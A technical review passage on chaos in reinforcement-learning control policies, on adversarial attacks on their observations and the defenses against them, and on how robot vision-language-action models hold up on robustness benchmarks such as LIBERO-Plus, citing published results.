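γ^(ln(1/δ)/λ) = δ^α, where α = -ln γ / λ.

The return can therefore change by up to some multiple of δ^α. When α is less than 1, the ratio of that change to δ can grow without limit as δ shrinks, so the return may have no slope for an algorithm to follow. Its graph can then be a fractal, which stays jagged however far you zoom in. With Dreamer's exponent on Walker Walk, α is about 0.06. Making a parameter change 100 times smaller would then lower the limit on the change in return by just 25%, compared with 99% for a smooth function.

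Wang and colleagues prove one version of this result for small changes in the starting state and another for small changes in the parameters. The same exponent appears in both, because a slightly different parameter leads to a slightly different action, after which the states separate as before. The practical consequences are different, though. Sensitivity to the start affects a finished policy every time it runs. Sensitivity to parameters makes training harder, and it ceases to matter once the parameters are fixed. (Closed loops can also amplify training noise in behavior cloning.)

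Wang and colleagues' theorem limits how rough the return can be, but it doesn't prove that the return is that rough. Young and Pugeault therefore overstate the theorem when they summarize it as saying that the return is a fractal above the threshold. If every state had the same cost, for example, the return would be smooth however chaotic the motion. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that the roughness appears when separated runs have different costs and the discount factor is close to 1. They also note that the return is smooth over a finite number of steps if the physics is differentiable. A return described as "fractal" in a 1,000-step episode may therefore be smooth in principle but change too steeply for a training algorithm to follow.

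Their experiments support that reading. They picked parameters at random for three simulated systems, moved a small distance along an estimated gradient and plotted the return. For the acrobot (a two-jointed pendulum), the plot grew rougher as the discount factor rose and had no visible slope at 0.99. For Hopper, the plot was almost a straight line at 0.8 but jagged at 0.99.

They also sampled parameters at various distances from each chosen point and measured how the variance of the return changed with distance. On a log-log plot, a smooth return gives a slope of about 2. An inverted pendulum, their example of a system without chaos, gave 1.98. The acrobot's slope was much lower, which put α at about 0.43. Because the parameters were random, these results describe where training might start and may not hold near a good policy.

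Algorithms such as PPO still often train successfully on chaotic tasks. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024), by the same researchers, attributes this to random variation in the policy's actions during training, which smooths the return by averaging it over nearby behavior. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) describes positive exponents as typical of many continuous-control tasks and links them to a training objective that changes rapidly as the policy changes.

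### Penalizing the spread of predicted futures

Young and Pugeault tried to make Dreamer less chaotic by changing what it was trained to do. The predictions of Dreamer's learned model contain some randomness. From each training state, the modified version predicts three futures and measures how far apart they are. It then adds this penalty to the quantity that training minimizes:

penalty = sum over future steps of [variance of predicted states + variance of the model's internal state].

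This penalty acts on the states that follow, whereas many other smoothness penalties limit how much the action changes with the observation. It is only a proxy for the Lyapunov exponent, because the three futures extend just 15 steps and can differ due to model uncertainty as well as the closed loop magnifying differences. Young and Pugeault acknowledge that the penalty may work less well where the model predicts poorly.

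The last two columns of the results table give the number of steps a gap of 0.0001 would take to grow to 1, which is 9.21/λ for an exponent of λ.

| Task | Return, without → with penalty | Exponent, without → with penalty | Steps without penalty | Steps with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointmass | 869.5 → 880.5 | 0.0326 → -0.0275 | 283 | never |
| Cartpole Balance | 978.6 → 970.5 | 0.0249 → 0.0231 | 370 | 399 |
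| Cartpole Swingup | 781.4 → 866.4 | 0.0149 → 0.0235 | 618 | 392 |
| Walker Stand | 973.0 → 961.6 | 0.1688 → 0.0654 | 55 | 141 |
| Walker Walk | 948.6 → 950.7 | 0.1614 → 0.1405 | 57 | 66 |
| Walker Run | 646.3 → 698.4 | 0.1345 → 0.1106 | 68 | 83 |
| Cheetah Run | 737.7 → 675.2 | 0.0337 → 0.0283 | 273 | 325 |

A gap of 1 has no single physical meaning because the state mixes meters, radians and speeds. In a joint angle, it would be about 57 degrees, and by then the two runs have little in common. The conversion also assumes steady growth, so the times are approximate.

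The penalty greatly reduced the exponent on Walker Stand and made it negative on Pointmass. On Walker Walk it delayed divergence by only about nine steps, or less than a quarter of a second. Measuring the starting state ten times more accurately wouldn't help much either, adding only 14 steps at the original exponent. The exponent stayed positive on six of the seven tasks, and on Cartpole Swingup it rose. Each task had only three training runs and the table gives no error ranges, so the smaller changes could be due to chance.

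Young and Pugeault also added random noise to the observations on six of the tasks, all but Pointmass. The penalized policies earned more reward than ordinary Dreamer on four tasks and about the same on Walker Stand and Cheetah Run. The gains didn't match the changes in exponent. Walker Stand had by far the largest fall in exponent of the six but gained little, while Cartpole Swingup gained despite its higher exponent. The penalty may therefore help with noise in some way other than by slowing the long-run growth of differences.

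In his doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement learning at the edge of chaos* (2026), Young describes the penalty as a tunable trade-off between task performance and predictability. The 62-point fall in return on Cheetah Run is the clearest sign in the table that the penalty can reduce task performance.

### Chaos in the environment and chaos from the policy

A positive exponent doesn't show whether the policy causes the chaos, because some systems are chaotic even without an agent. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) distinguishes systems in which an agent can suppress the chaos from those in which it can't.

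One of their suppressible examples is the logistic map, a formula for a single number x:

x(t+1) = (3.8 + a) x(t) (1 - x(t)),

where the agent chooses a between -0.1 and 0.1. If a stays at zero, x wanders chaotically. It would stay put at about 0.737, but any small deviation from that value grows 1.8-fold at each step. Within about 0.01 of the value, however, a well-chosen a can cancel nearly the whole deviation at once. The agent can therefore wait until the chaotic motion brings x close enough and then hold it there.

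Their other type of task puts a swimmer in a swirling current. The swimmer is too weak to move directly to its goal, so it has to use the current to get there. Unlike in the DeepMind tasks, a no-action baseline would show chaos here, because the current itself is chaotic and the policy cannot change that. But a policy can choose routes along which the chaos matters less. Rudd-Jones and colleagues observe that the swimmers' routes became more regular as training progressed.

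When chaos remains, the distribution of returns can be more predictable than any one run. Rudd-Jones and colleagues prove that this distribution can vary smoothly with the starting state even where individual runs diverge exponentially. The proof requires some randomness in the system, such as sensor noise, and the result offers no advantage when the environment is fully deterministic and fully observed.

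They tested the idea by comparing DQN with QR-DQN, a variant that learns the whole distribution of returns instead of only the average. QR-DQN's advantage over DQN was clearer in the two currents than in the two tasks where the agent could suppress the chaos. PPO learned about five times as fast as either and achieved the highest return on every task except the logistic map.

The no-action baseline did not show whether a walking robot has to be chaotic to walk well. In *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault (2026) tested this by changing the reward while keeping the robot and its physics the same. They argue that ordinary rewards leave much of the body unconstrained. In Humanoid Walk, for example, the reward constrains only the torso's height, angle and speed, so differences in the rest of the body can grow without direct penalty.

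Their method, also called GIFT, takes a trained policy and runs it from 128 starting states for 1,000 steps each. It keeps the run with the highest return as a reference. At every later training step, it finds the point on the reference run closest to the robot's current observation and takes the point after it as the target. The new reward is

1 / (5.67 d² + 1),

where d is the distance between the robot's next observation and the target. The reward is 1 for an exact match and 0.15 at a distance of 1. The policy then trains on this reward alone. Because it covers every observed variable, differences anywhere in the observed body now cost something.

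| Task | Algorithm | Return, before → after GIFT | Exponent, before → after GIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | SAC | 975.7 → 974.4 | 0.0661 → 0.0047 |
| Walker Run | SAC | 758.8 → 735.1 | 0.0841 → 0.0106 |
| Humanoid Walk | SAC | 919.6 → 939.7 | 0.1918 → 0.0034 |
| Humanoid Run | SAC | 282.1 → 345.5 | 0.2058 → 0.0040 |
| Walker Walk | PPO | 960.5 → 903.8 | 0.0455 → 0.0526 |
| Walker Run | PPO | 656.2 → 634.9 | 0.1068 → 0.0635 |
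| Humanoid Walk | PPO | 27.6 → 3.7 | 0.0117 → 0.0048 |
| Humanoid Run | PPO | 11.8 → 7.6 | 0.0096 → 0.0064 |

The SAC results are strong evidence that the policy caused most of the chaos. On Humanoid Walk, fine-tuning made the exponent 56 times smaller and slightly raised the return, while the body and physics stayed the same. A gap of 0.0001 would have taken 48 steps to grow to 1 before fine-tuning and about 2,700 steps afterward, far longer than the episode. Young and Pugeault illustrate one example in which the robot eventually fell under the original policy but stayed upright under the fine-tuned one from the same start.

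PPO benefited much less. Its exponent fell by at most a factor of about three on any of the six tasks, although Young and Pugeault report a reduction of about an order of magnitude for both algorithms. On Walker Walk, PPO's exponent rose slightly, though by less than the uncertainty. A low exponent also doesn't by itself mean that a policy is good. PPO's humanoid policies had small exponents even before fine-tuning, but they had barely learned to move, with returns of 27.6 and 11.8 out of 1,000.

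All the fine-tuned exponents in the table are still above zero, which may be close to the best possible for a walking robot. If the policy ignores the robot's horizontal position, a robot that starts one centimeter farther forward will take the same steps and stay one centimeter ahead. That gap never shrinks, so the largest exponent can't be negative. An exponent of 0.0034 corresponds to a 30-fold increase in a small difference over 1,000 steps, which steady drift could produce without chaos.

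GIFT also ties the policy to one successful run, and Young and Pugeault warn that the robot may not converge on that run from starting states far from those used to generate it. Relay evaluation would be a good way to test how far the new stability extends.

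## Testing a policy with noisy or tampered observations

Testing new starts and comparing nearby runs both assume that the policy receives accurate observations. To see what happens when the observations are wrong, the tester changes the numbers that reach the policy but not the environment itself. Most studies set the perturbation budget as a single value, ε, and let each number in the observation change by up to ε at each step. For an 8-bit image with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1, an ε of 1/255 is one brightness level.

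Even a small budget allows far more changes than anyone could try, so the tests differ mainly in how they search for harmful ones. The table lists them roughly from the weakest search to the strongest.

| Test | What the tester needs | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | The size and distribution of the noise | The policy copes with noise of that kind |
| Gradient-based changes | The policy's network, or a similar policy as a stand-in | Making the preferred action less likely does little harm |
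| Changes at decisive moments | The same, plus action probabilities or value estimates | Brief faults at those moments do little harm |
| Changes guided by a value estimate | The network and an estimate of the return from each action | The search found no observation that triggers an action the estimate rates as bad |
| Learned adversary | Many runs of the policy, with the true states and rewards | A long search for harmful sequences of changes failed |

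### Random noise and gradients

*Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) added random noise to every frame that a policy received in the Atari game Pong. Noise of up to 0.02 per pixel barely affected the policy's play, while noise of up to 0.05 severely damaged it. Changes computed from the network's gradient damaged play at far lower levels, such as 0.001.

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, computed such changes with the fast gradient sign method:

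change to each input = ε × sign(∂J/∂input)

Here J is a loss that grows as the policy puts less probability on the action that was most probable before the frame was altered. The method calculates whether raising each pixel's value would increase or decrease J, then moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that increases J. This takes only one gradient calculation per frame, because the method treats the network as linear near the current observation.

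Random noise is so much weaker than the gradient method because its effects on the output mostly cancel out. Suppose that an output of the network is a weighted sum of d inputs, with weights of equal size. The gradient method changes every input in the direction that pushes the output the same way. If the noise is uniform between -ε and ε, the gradient method moves the output √(3d) times as far as the noise typically does. Huang and colleagues' policies received four 84-by-84-pixel images, or 28,224 numbers, so the ratio is about 290. For the four cart-pole numbers, it is only 3.5. A policy that works from images can therefore easily pass a noise test and still be very fragile.

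Huang and colleagues tested policies from three training algorithms on four Atari games. In many cases, changing pixels by ε = 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level, cut the return by half or more. Saving the altered image in 8-bit form would erase so small a change, so an attacker would have to alter the pixel values inside the program. Concentrating the same total change on a few pixels did even more harm. In Pong, this attack added a fake ball below the real one.

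The tester doesn't need access to the network being tested. Huang and colleagues also computed the changes on a second policy trained for the same game, then used them against the first. These changes did less harm, especially when the two policies were trained with different algorithms, but they still lowered the return significantly in most games.

### Choosing the moment

A wrong move in Pong hardly matters while the ball is far away, but it can lose the point when the ball is about to reach the paddle. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, identified such moments from the policy's own preferences:

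c(s) = probability of the most preferred action - probability of the least preferred action

The attack altered the observation only when c(s) exceeded a threshold, and was designed to make the policy take its least preferred action. On five Atari games, it lowered the reward as much as attacking at every step did, with a quarter as many attacks.

Kos and Song attacked the policy when its value estimate was high, which in Pong means that the policy is close to scoring. This altered about 120 frames per episode and was very effective. Altering every tenth frame, about 125 per episode, had little effect. A test that blanks out a sensor at random moments can therefore miss the few moments when a brief fault would matter.

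Lin and colleagues also steered policies toward a state of the attacker's choice. They trained a model to predict future frames and used it to compare 2,000 possible action sequences. They chose a sequence that should end near the target, altered the observation so that the policy would take the first action in that sequence, and then planned again from the new state. The policy reached the target in more than 70% of attempts.

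### Using a value estimate

An action that the policy rarely takes isn't necessarily a bad one. A value-guided attack looks for the false observation ŝ that minimizes

Q(s, π(ŝ)),

where s is the true state, π(ŝ) is the action that the false observation triggers, and Q estimates the return from taking that action in s. The attack is only as good as this estimate.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020, a different group from the one that multiplied starting states) pointed out a problem with how PPO policies had been tested, in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. PPO learns the value of states but not of actions, so testers had looked for a false observation with a low state value. Such an observation looks like a bad situation, but it may not make the policy act wrongly.

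One proposed replacement, Robust Sarsa, learns a new Q-function from runs of the finished policy, with a penalty that stops Q from changing sharply when the action changes slightly. The other, the maximal action difference attack, needs no value estimate and searches for the observation that changes the action most.

The return of a PPO policy controlling the simulated Humanoid depended heavily on the choice of attack. It was 5,271 without an attack, 5,648 under random noise and 5,495 under the attack based on state values, so a tester who tried only these two attacks would have judged the policy robust. With the same budget, the maximal action difference attack reduced the return to 1,140 and Robust Sarsa reduced it to 1,036.

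### The state-adversarial decision process

Most of these attacks choose each change for its immediate effect. A worse sequence might do little harm at first while it leads the policy toward a trap. To define the worst sequence, Zhang and colleagues introduced the state-adversarial decision process in their 2020 paper. Each step works like this:

1. The environment is in its true state s.
2. An adversary ν picks a false observation ν(s) from B(s), the set that the budget allows.
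3. The policy chooses an action a with probability π(a | ν(s)).
4. The environment moves to the next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a) and pays the reward R(s, a, s′). Both depend on the true state.

For a given policy and adversary, the expected discounted return from s is

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | ν(s)) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)].

The false observation appears only inside the policy. To get the worst case, the adversary picks the most harmful observation in every state:

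V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)].

Zhang and colleagues proved that a tester can solve this equation by starting from any guess for V and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Working through every state is practical only in small problems, but the result shows that each fixed policy has a definite worst case.

Finding the best policy is harder when an adversary alters the observations. Zhang and colleagues proved that, unlike in an ordinary decision process, there may be no single policy that is best from every state, and acting well may require randomness. Their proof covers policies that act only on the current observation.

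A one-step version of cart-pole shows why. The pole leans left or right, and the policy pushes once, earning a reward of 1 if it pushes the way the pole leans. The adversary can make the sensor report either direction.

| Policy | Worst-case reward, pole leaning left | Worst-case reward, pole leaning right |
|---|---|---|
| Push the way the sensor reports | 0 | 0 |
| Always push left | 1 | 0 |
| Always push right | 0 | 1 |
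| Flip a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Every deterministic policy does worse than the coin-flip policy in at least one state. No policy is best in both states, because the two worst-case rewards can't add up to more than 1. But a designer who knows how often each state occurs can choose the policy with the highest average worst-case reward. If the pole leans left 70% of the time, that policy is to always push left, which averages 0.7.

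### Learning the worst adversary

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, turned the search for the worst case into a reinforcement learning problem. Once the policy is fixed, the adversary can treat it as part of the environment. The adversary's action is the false observation ŝ, its reward is the policy's reward with the sign reversed, and the next state follows the probabilities

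p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a).

The adversary's problem is an ordinary decision process, so an optimal adversary exists and any reinforcement learning algorithm can search for it without access to the policy's network. In the experiments, PPO trained a second network to output a change to the observation, and the program then reduced the change to fit the budget.

Even a policy that doesn't use a neural network can be vulnerable to tampered observations. In a small grid world, the policy was an exact table of the best moves, but an adversary that could report any neighboring cell instead of the true one made it walk into a trap repeatedly. A policy with memory, which a solver computed for that one adversary, almost eliminated the damage, though a new adversary trained against this policy might still find a weakness.

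The next table gives average returns for PPO policies on four simulated robots. The last column comes from *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), which used the same attack budgets.

| Robot (ε) | No attack | Random noise | Maximal action difference | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary | Sun and colleagues' adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (0.075) | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
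| Walker2d (0.05) | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah (0.15) | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | -660 | -356 |
| Ant (0.15) | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | -872 | -2,580 |

Robust Sarsa could make Ant and HalfCheetah stop moving. The learned adversary made them run backward, which is why their returns are negative.

An adversary that has to choose a change for every input learns slowly when there are many inputs. Sun and colleagues therefore split the job in two. A learned "director" decides which way to push the policy's action, and a gradient calculation finds an observation that pushes it that way. In an Atari game, the director chooses among at most 18 actions instead of setting thousands of pixels. The gradient calculation again requires access to the policy's network.

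In Pong, a DQN policy normally won by 21 points. With an ε of 0.0002, it still won by 20 against an adversary that had to learn the pixel changes directly, but it lost by 21, the worst possible score, against Sun and colleagues' adversary. A learned adversary may fail because its training went badly, so passing the test means little without evidence that the same adversary can defeat other policies.

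Testers usually train many adversaries and report the lowest return, which introduces a smaller error in the other direction by making the return under attack look too low. In the 2021 experiments, one defended Walker2d policy had an average return of 2,908 over 50 episodes, with a standard deviation of 1,136, so the standard error of the average was about 160. The lowest of a hundred such averages will be too low partly by chance, so the tester should rerun the adversary that produced it on fresh episodes.

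### Choosing a budget

In the robot experiments, an ε of 0.075 applies to normalized readings, so the physical error it allows depends on the reading. Normalizing usually means subtracting the reading's average over training and dividing by its standard deviation. If a joint angle had a standard deviation of 0.2 radians, an ε of 0.075 would allow an error of 0.015 radians, or about 0.9 degrees. If the joint's speed had a standard deviation of 4 radians per second, the same ε would allow an error of 0.3 radians per second.

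It makes more sense to base the error limits on the sensors. The tester divides the largest error expected from each sensor by the standard deviation used for normalizing. If the angle can be wrong by 0.5 degrees and the speed by 0.1 radians per second, the limits are about 0.044 for the angle and 0.025 for the speed. A single ε of 0.044 for both would allow speed errors about 75% larger than the sensor produces. The tester also has to decide whether errors can change freely at every step, drift slowly or stay constant. If software calculates speed from successive angle readings, the two errors are linked, and the test should use only combinations that can occur together.

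Two policies tested at the same ε may have faced different physical errors. If each policy has its own normalization, the one that moved more widely in training has larger standard deviations, so the same ε allows larger physical errors in its observations.

Results at different budgets are even harder to compare. A larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows, so the worst-case return can only stay the same or fall as ε grows, but it may fall suddenly. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), one group of defended controllers for a simulated car had a safety cost of zero under attack at budgets up to 0.10, but 29 to 68 at 0.20. An undefended controller had a cost of 257 at 0.20. The result at 0.10 or 0.20 alone would not have been enough to rank the defended controllers against others tested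 at a different budget.

Image budgets vary enormously. Sun and colleagues went down to 0.0002, Zhang and colleagues used 1/255 on Atari games in 2020, and the benchmark *RobustRLlib* (2026) uses 8/255 for a car-racing game. The largest of these is more than 150 times the smallest. A useful report gives the return at several budgets, starting from zero, and states each one in physical units or brightness levels. (A moved camera or new lighting can change pixels by far more than any of these budgets, and needs its own test.)

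### Sensitive directions shared across states and games

An attack that recomputes its changes for every frame needs constant access to the observations. But in Pong, Kos and Song did just as much damage by computing a change once and reusing it for the next nine frames.

Ezgi Korkmaz took this much further in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*. She defines a high-sensitivity direction as a pattern of changes that greatly lowers the return, although random changes of the same overall size hardly affect it. She computed a direction from one randomly chosen frame, then added it to every frame of another episode. She also added patterns from one game to another. The policies were DQN variants, and the table gives the average loss in score over 10 episodes. A loss of 100% means the policy scored as low as it would by choosing the worst possible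 action every time.

| Game | Random pattern | Pattern from the same game | Pattern from another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 7.8% | 76.4% | 49.6% |
| RoadRunner | 2.7% | 96.1% | 81.6% |
| JamesBond | 3.8% | 61.2% | 91.0% |
| CrazyClimber | 5.4% | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| TimePilot | 3.1% | 51.7% | 31.2% |
| Pong | 4.5% | 100.0% | 94.6% |

A fixed pattern can do more harm than one recomputed for every frame. In JamesBond, the recomputed patterns reduced performance by only 9.8%, because they pushed the policy toward a different action each time. The fixed pattern kept pushing it toward the same action, which stopped the character from jumping far enough to clear obstacles.

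Korkmaz concludes that the sensitive directions come from the games, which contain features that are useful for choosing actions but easy to disturb. The evidence that these directions are shared is stronger within a game than between games. The table uses a method that favors changes to fewer pixels. With another standard method, patterns from a different game did no more harm than random ones in BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot. All the policies were also closely related networks playing Atari games, so some of the overlap may come from the networks. Testing with fixed patterns as well as changing ones is useful because a mark on a lens is also a fixed pattern.

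### Why test the worst case without an attacker?

Many robots will never face anyone who can rewrite their sensor readings 50 times a second, so an engineer might reasonably say that a worst-case test covers an event that won't happen to them. Worst-case errors can do far more harm than random ones. Ant kept 93% of its return under random noise at the same budget that let a learned adversary make it run backward.

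A policy's expected return under any observation errors within the budget can't be lower than its worst-case return for that budget. If the true worst case is 3,000, the expected return will be at least 3,000 under random noise, a constant bias, slow drift or any mixture of them, so the tester doesn't need to know which kind of error will occur.

The worst case can be an ordinary fault, such as a constant sensor error. In the one-number controller with a gain of 0.25, a constant error of ε moves the resting point by 5ε, and no other sequence of errors up to ε can push the state further. Independent random errors of up to ε give a typical spread of only 0.46ε. A test with random noise would therefore underestimate the effect of a misaligned sensor by a factor of about ten.

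A policy can do worse under real noise than under the strongest attack tested, for two reasons. First, the attack may not have found the worst case. If it leaves a return of 3,000, the true worst case could be lower, and only a proof can rule that out. Second, real noise can exceed the attack's budget, which limits how far it can change each reading. Suppose a robot has 11 sensor readings with independent, normally distributed noise, and the tester sets each limit at three standard deviations. At least one reading will be over its limit in about 3% of steps, or roughly 30 steps in a 1,000-step run.

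To predict everyday performance, a tester should therefore use noise measured from the real sensors. The worst-case test is more useful when tampering is possible, when nobody knows what form the errors will take, or when a single failure would do serious damage.

### Attacks on defended policies

Stronger attacks have repeatedly lowered the scores of policies that seemed robust. SA-PPO, a defense that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020, trains a policy to keep its actions similar when observations change slightly. On Ant, an SA-PPO policy had a return of 2,511 against the learned adversary of 2021 but -1,296 against Sun and colleagues' adversary from later that year. A policy trained against a learned adversary fell from 3,765 to 220. Korkmaz's fixed patterns also work on defended policies. A pattern computed from an ordinary Pong policy lowered a defended Pong policy's score by 100%,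 compared with 1.9% for a random pattern.

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) reran the main attacks on ordinary PPO, SA-PPO and two later defenses, RADIAL-PPO and WocaR-PPO. These are the returns on Walker2d with an ε of 0.05.

| Policy | No attack | Random noise | Maximal action difference | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary | Sun and colleagues' adversary |
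|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4,622 | 4,628 | 4,507 | 1,062 | 719 | 336 |
| SA-PPO | 4,875 | 4,907 | 4,833 | 2,775 | 3,356 | 997 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 2,531 | 2,170 | 2,316 | 1,239 | 426 | 1,353 |
| WocaR-PPO | 4,226 | 4,347 | 4,373 | 3,358 | 2,385 | 1,064 |

The strongest attack on each defended policy cut its return by 75% to 83%. SA-PPO and WocaR-PPO still had about three times the return of ordinary PPO under attack, so those defenses do help. RADIAL-PPO did hardly better than ordinary PPO under the strongest attack, and much worse than it without an attack.

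No single attack was strongest against every policy. The learned adversary did the most harm to RADIAL-PPO, and Sun and colleagues' adversary did the most harm to the others. On Hopper, the older Robust Sarsa attack lowered WocaR-PPO's return to 1,171, while the two learned attacks left it at 1,452 and 2,124. Results also vary between training runs of the same defense. Under Sun and colleagues' attack on Ant at an ε of 0.15, the SA-PPO policy in the 2025 experiments had a return of 2,355, while the 2021 policy had scored -1,296.

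Searching for the worst case still takes a lot of computation. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) describes directly learned adversaries as inefficient when observations contain many numbers. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) cites a 2024 attack that links its changes to observations from one step to the next and weakens robust policies further.

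*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* tests an attacker that has no access to the controller's network and learns from 20 recorded episodes. The paper measures the safety cost, where lower is better, of controllers trained against altered observations. In a task where a car drives in a circle, these defended controllers had a cost of 0.1 to 15 under random changes with a budget of ε = 0.10, compared with 48 for an undefended controller. The attack raised the defended controllers' cost to between 65 and 72 at the same budget. In a different car task, some defended controllers had no safety cost at ε = 0.10, but they drove more slowly even without an attack, with returns of 721 to 794 compared with 853 for the undefended controller. Each result comes from a single trained controller per defense and task, so the exact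 figures could change with retraining.

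## How current robot policies respond to a changed start pose or camera

Vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and a written instruction, are a good example because researchers have changed both their starting states and their observations. Moving the arm before a task begins changes the true state, while moving a camera changes only the images the policy receives.

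Many studies test robot policies on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. By 2025 several policies succeeded in more than 95% of attempts. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the same policies often failed after a moderate change to the scene.

### Seven kinds of change

LIBERO-Plus changes the arm's starting pose, the outside camera, the object layout, the instruction's wording, the lighting, the background textures or the image quality (by adding blur or fog). Fei and colleagues generated 14,000 variants of the LIBERO tasks and ran ten models on them. They removed the variants that all or most of the models solved, leaving 10,030 tasks in the final benchmark.

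The start-pose tests added random offsets of 0.1 to 0.5 to the arm's joint angles. These numbers seem to give the overall size of the change across all joints, in radians. Spread evenly over seven joints, an offset of 0.5 turns each by about 11 degrees. Applied to the base joint alone, it moves a gripper that is half a meter from that joint by about 25 cm.

The camera changes affect only the outside camera, not the one on the robot's wrist. They move it up to twice as far from the scene, shift it around the scene within cones of 15 to 75 degrees, or turn it in place by 2 to 10 degrees.

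The table gives success rates for six of the models, measured before Fei and colleagues removed the easier variants.

| Model | No change | Start pose | Camera | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2% | 6.6% | 15.8% | 79.6% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 24.8% | 66.4% | 73.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 37.2% | 59.7% | 85.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera | 95.3% | 43.7% | 16.8% | 68.2% |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 36.7% | 58.3% | 87.9% |
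| UniVLA | 95.2% | 50.3% | 4.3% | 59.1% |

Changing the start pose and changing the camera expose different weaknesses. UniVLA had the best start-pose score of all ten models but almost never succeeded with a changed camera. Removing the wrist camera from OpenVLA-OFT lowered its score on the camera test by 43 points but raised its score on the start-pose test by 6.5. This may be because a new arm pose changes the wrist camera's view much more than the outside camera's.

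Reinforcement learning made little difference. RIPT-VLA is OpenVLA-OFT trained further by practicing tasks and learning from success or failure. It scored within 1.5 points of OpenVLA-OFT on both tests.

### Six newer systems

About a year later, *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer systems on the final LIBERO-Plus tasks. None had trained on the changes. Four are vision-language-action models. The other two, FastWAM and Cosmos Policy, are world-action models, which also use a learned model of how a scene will develop.

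| System | Unchanged tasks | "Robot" axis | Camera | Status of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.5% | 75.1% | 70.6% | Faithful to the official procedure |
| FastWAM | 96.6% | 72.0% | 44.7% | Faithful to the official procedure |
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 97.9% | 68.4% | 57.0% | Near-reproduction |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.1% | 55.6% | 40.2% | Awaiting verification |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.6% | 52.6% | 72.7% | Awaiting verification |
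| GR00T-N1.7 | 97.9% | 38.4% | 64.4% | Faithful to the official procedure |

The six systems score within 1.58 points of each other on the unchanged tasks but are almost 37 points apart on the robot axis. Their unchanged scores also don't predict which one handles change best, since π0.5 had the lowest unchanged score and the highest average over the six kinds of change other than wording.

The robot-axis scores in IndustrialVLA-Bench are evidence about start poses, not about other robots. The study ran the official LIBERO-Plus tasks, and LIBERO-Plus defines this axis as the arm's initial joint angles. IndustrialVLA-Bench describes the axis as a change of "robot appearance or embodiment", but π0.5 succeeding three times in four on these tasks doesn't show that it would do as well on a different robot.

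The two studies suggest limited progress, more with changed start poses than with changed cameras. On the final benchmark, which is slightly harder than the first set of variants, π0 scored 6.0% with a changed start pose and its successor π0.5 scored 75.1%. The best start-pose score rose from 46.2% to 75.1%. The best camera score for a model that had not trained on the changes rose from 65.1% to about 71%, or 73% if the Cosmos Policy result is correct. GR00T-N1.7 scored 38.4% with a changed start pose, which would have been an ordinary result in 2025. A new model may therefore handle a changed start pose well, but a buyer can't assume that it will.

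The task selection favors the newer systems. Fei and colleagues removed the tasks that the 2025 models had solved, which lowered the older scores. The best 2025 start-pose score was only 50.3% before the removal, so this effect is too small to explain the gain.

*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) lists another group's scores for π0.5, which are 76.6% with a changed start pose and 72.0% with a changed camera. Both are within 1.5 points of the scores in the table. The high success rate with changed start poses shows that the task can still be done from at least three-quarters of them, so the older models' failures there were mostly due to the models themselves.

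The comparison can't show why π0.5 did better, because the systems differ in training data, size and design. IndustrialVLA-Bench warns against crediting any one of these. Its error ranges also understate the uncertainty, because the three runs behind each score repeat the same tasks. With 1,550 start-pose tasks, sampling alone adds an uncertainty of about two points either way, and more if variants of the same original task tend to succeed or fail together. This is too small to account for the 37-point gap, but it makes the three-point gap between π0.5 and FastWAM less certain.

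### When a stable score comes from ignoring an input

Rewording the instruction did surprisingly little harm to some of the 2025 models. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, still succeeded in 81.5% of attempts. Fei and colleagues ran two tests to find out whether the model understood the new wording or hardly used the instruction at all.

In one test, OpenVLA-OFT received a blank instruction. Its success rate barely changed on LIBERO's object tasks and fell significantly only on the long, multi-step tasks. LIBERO's scenes are repetitive enough that the arrangement of objects can reveal the task, so a policy can do well without the instruction.

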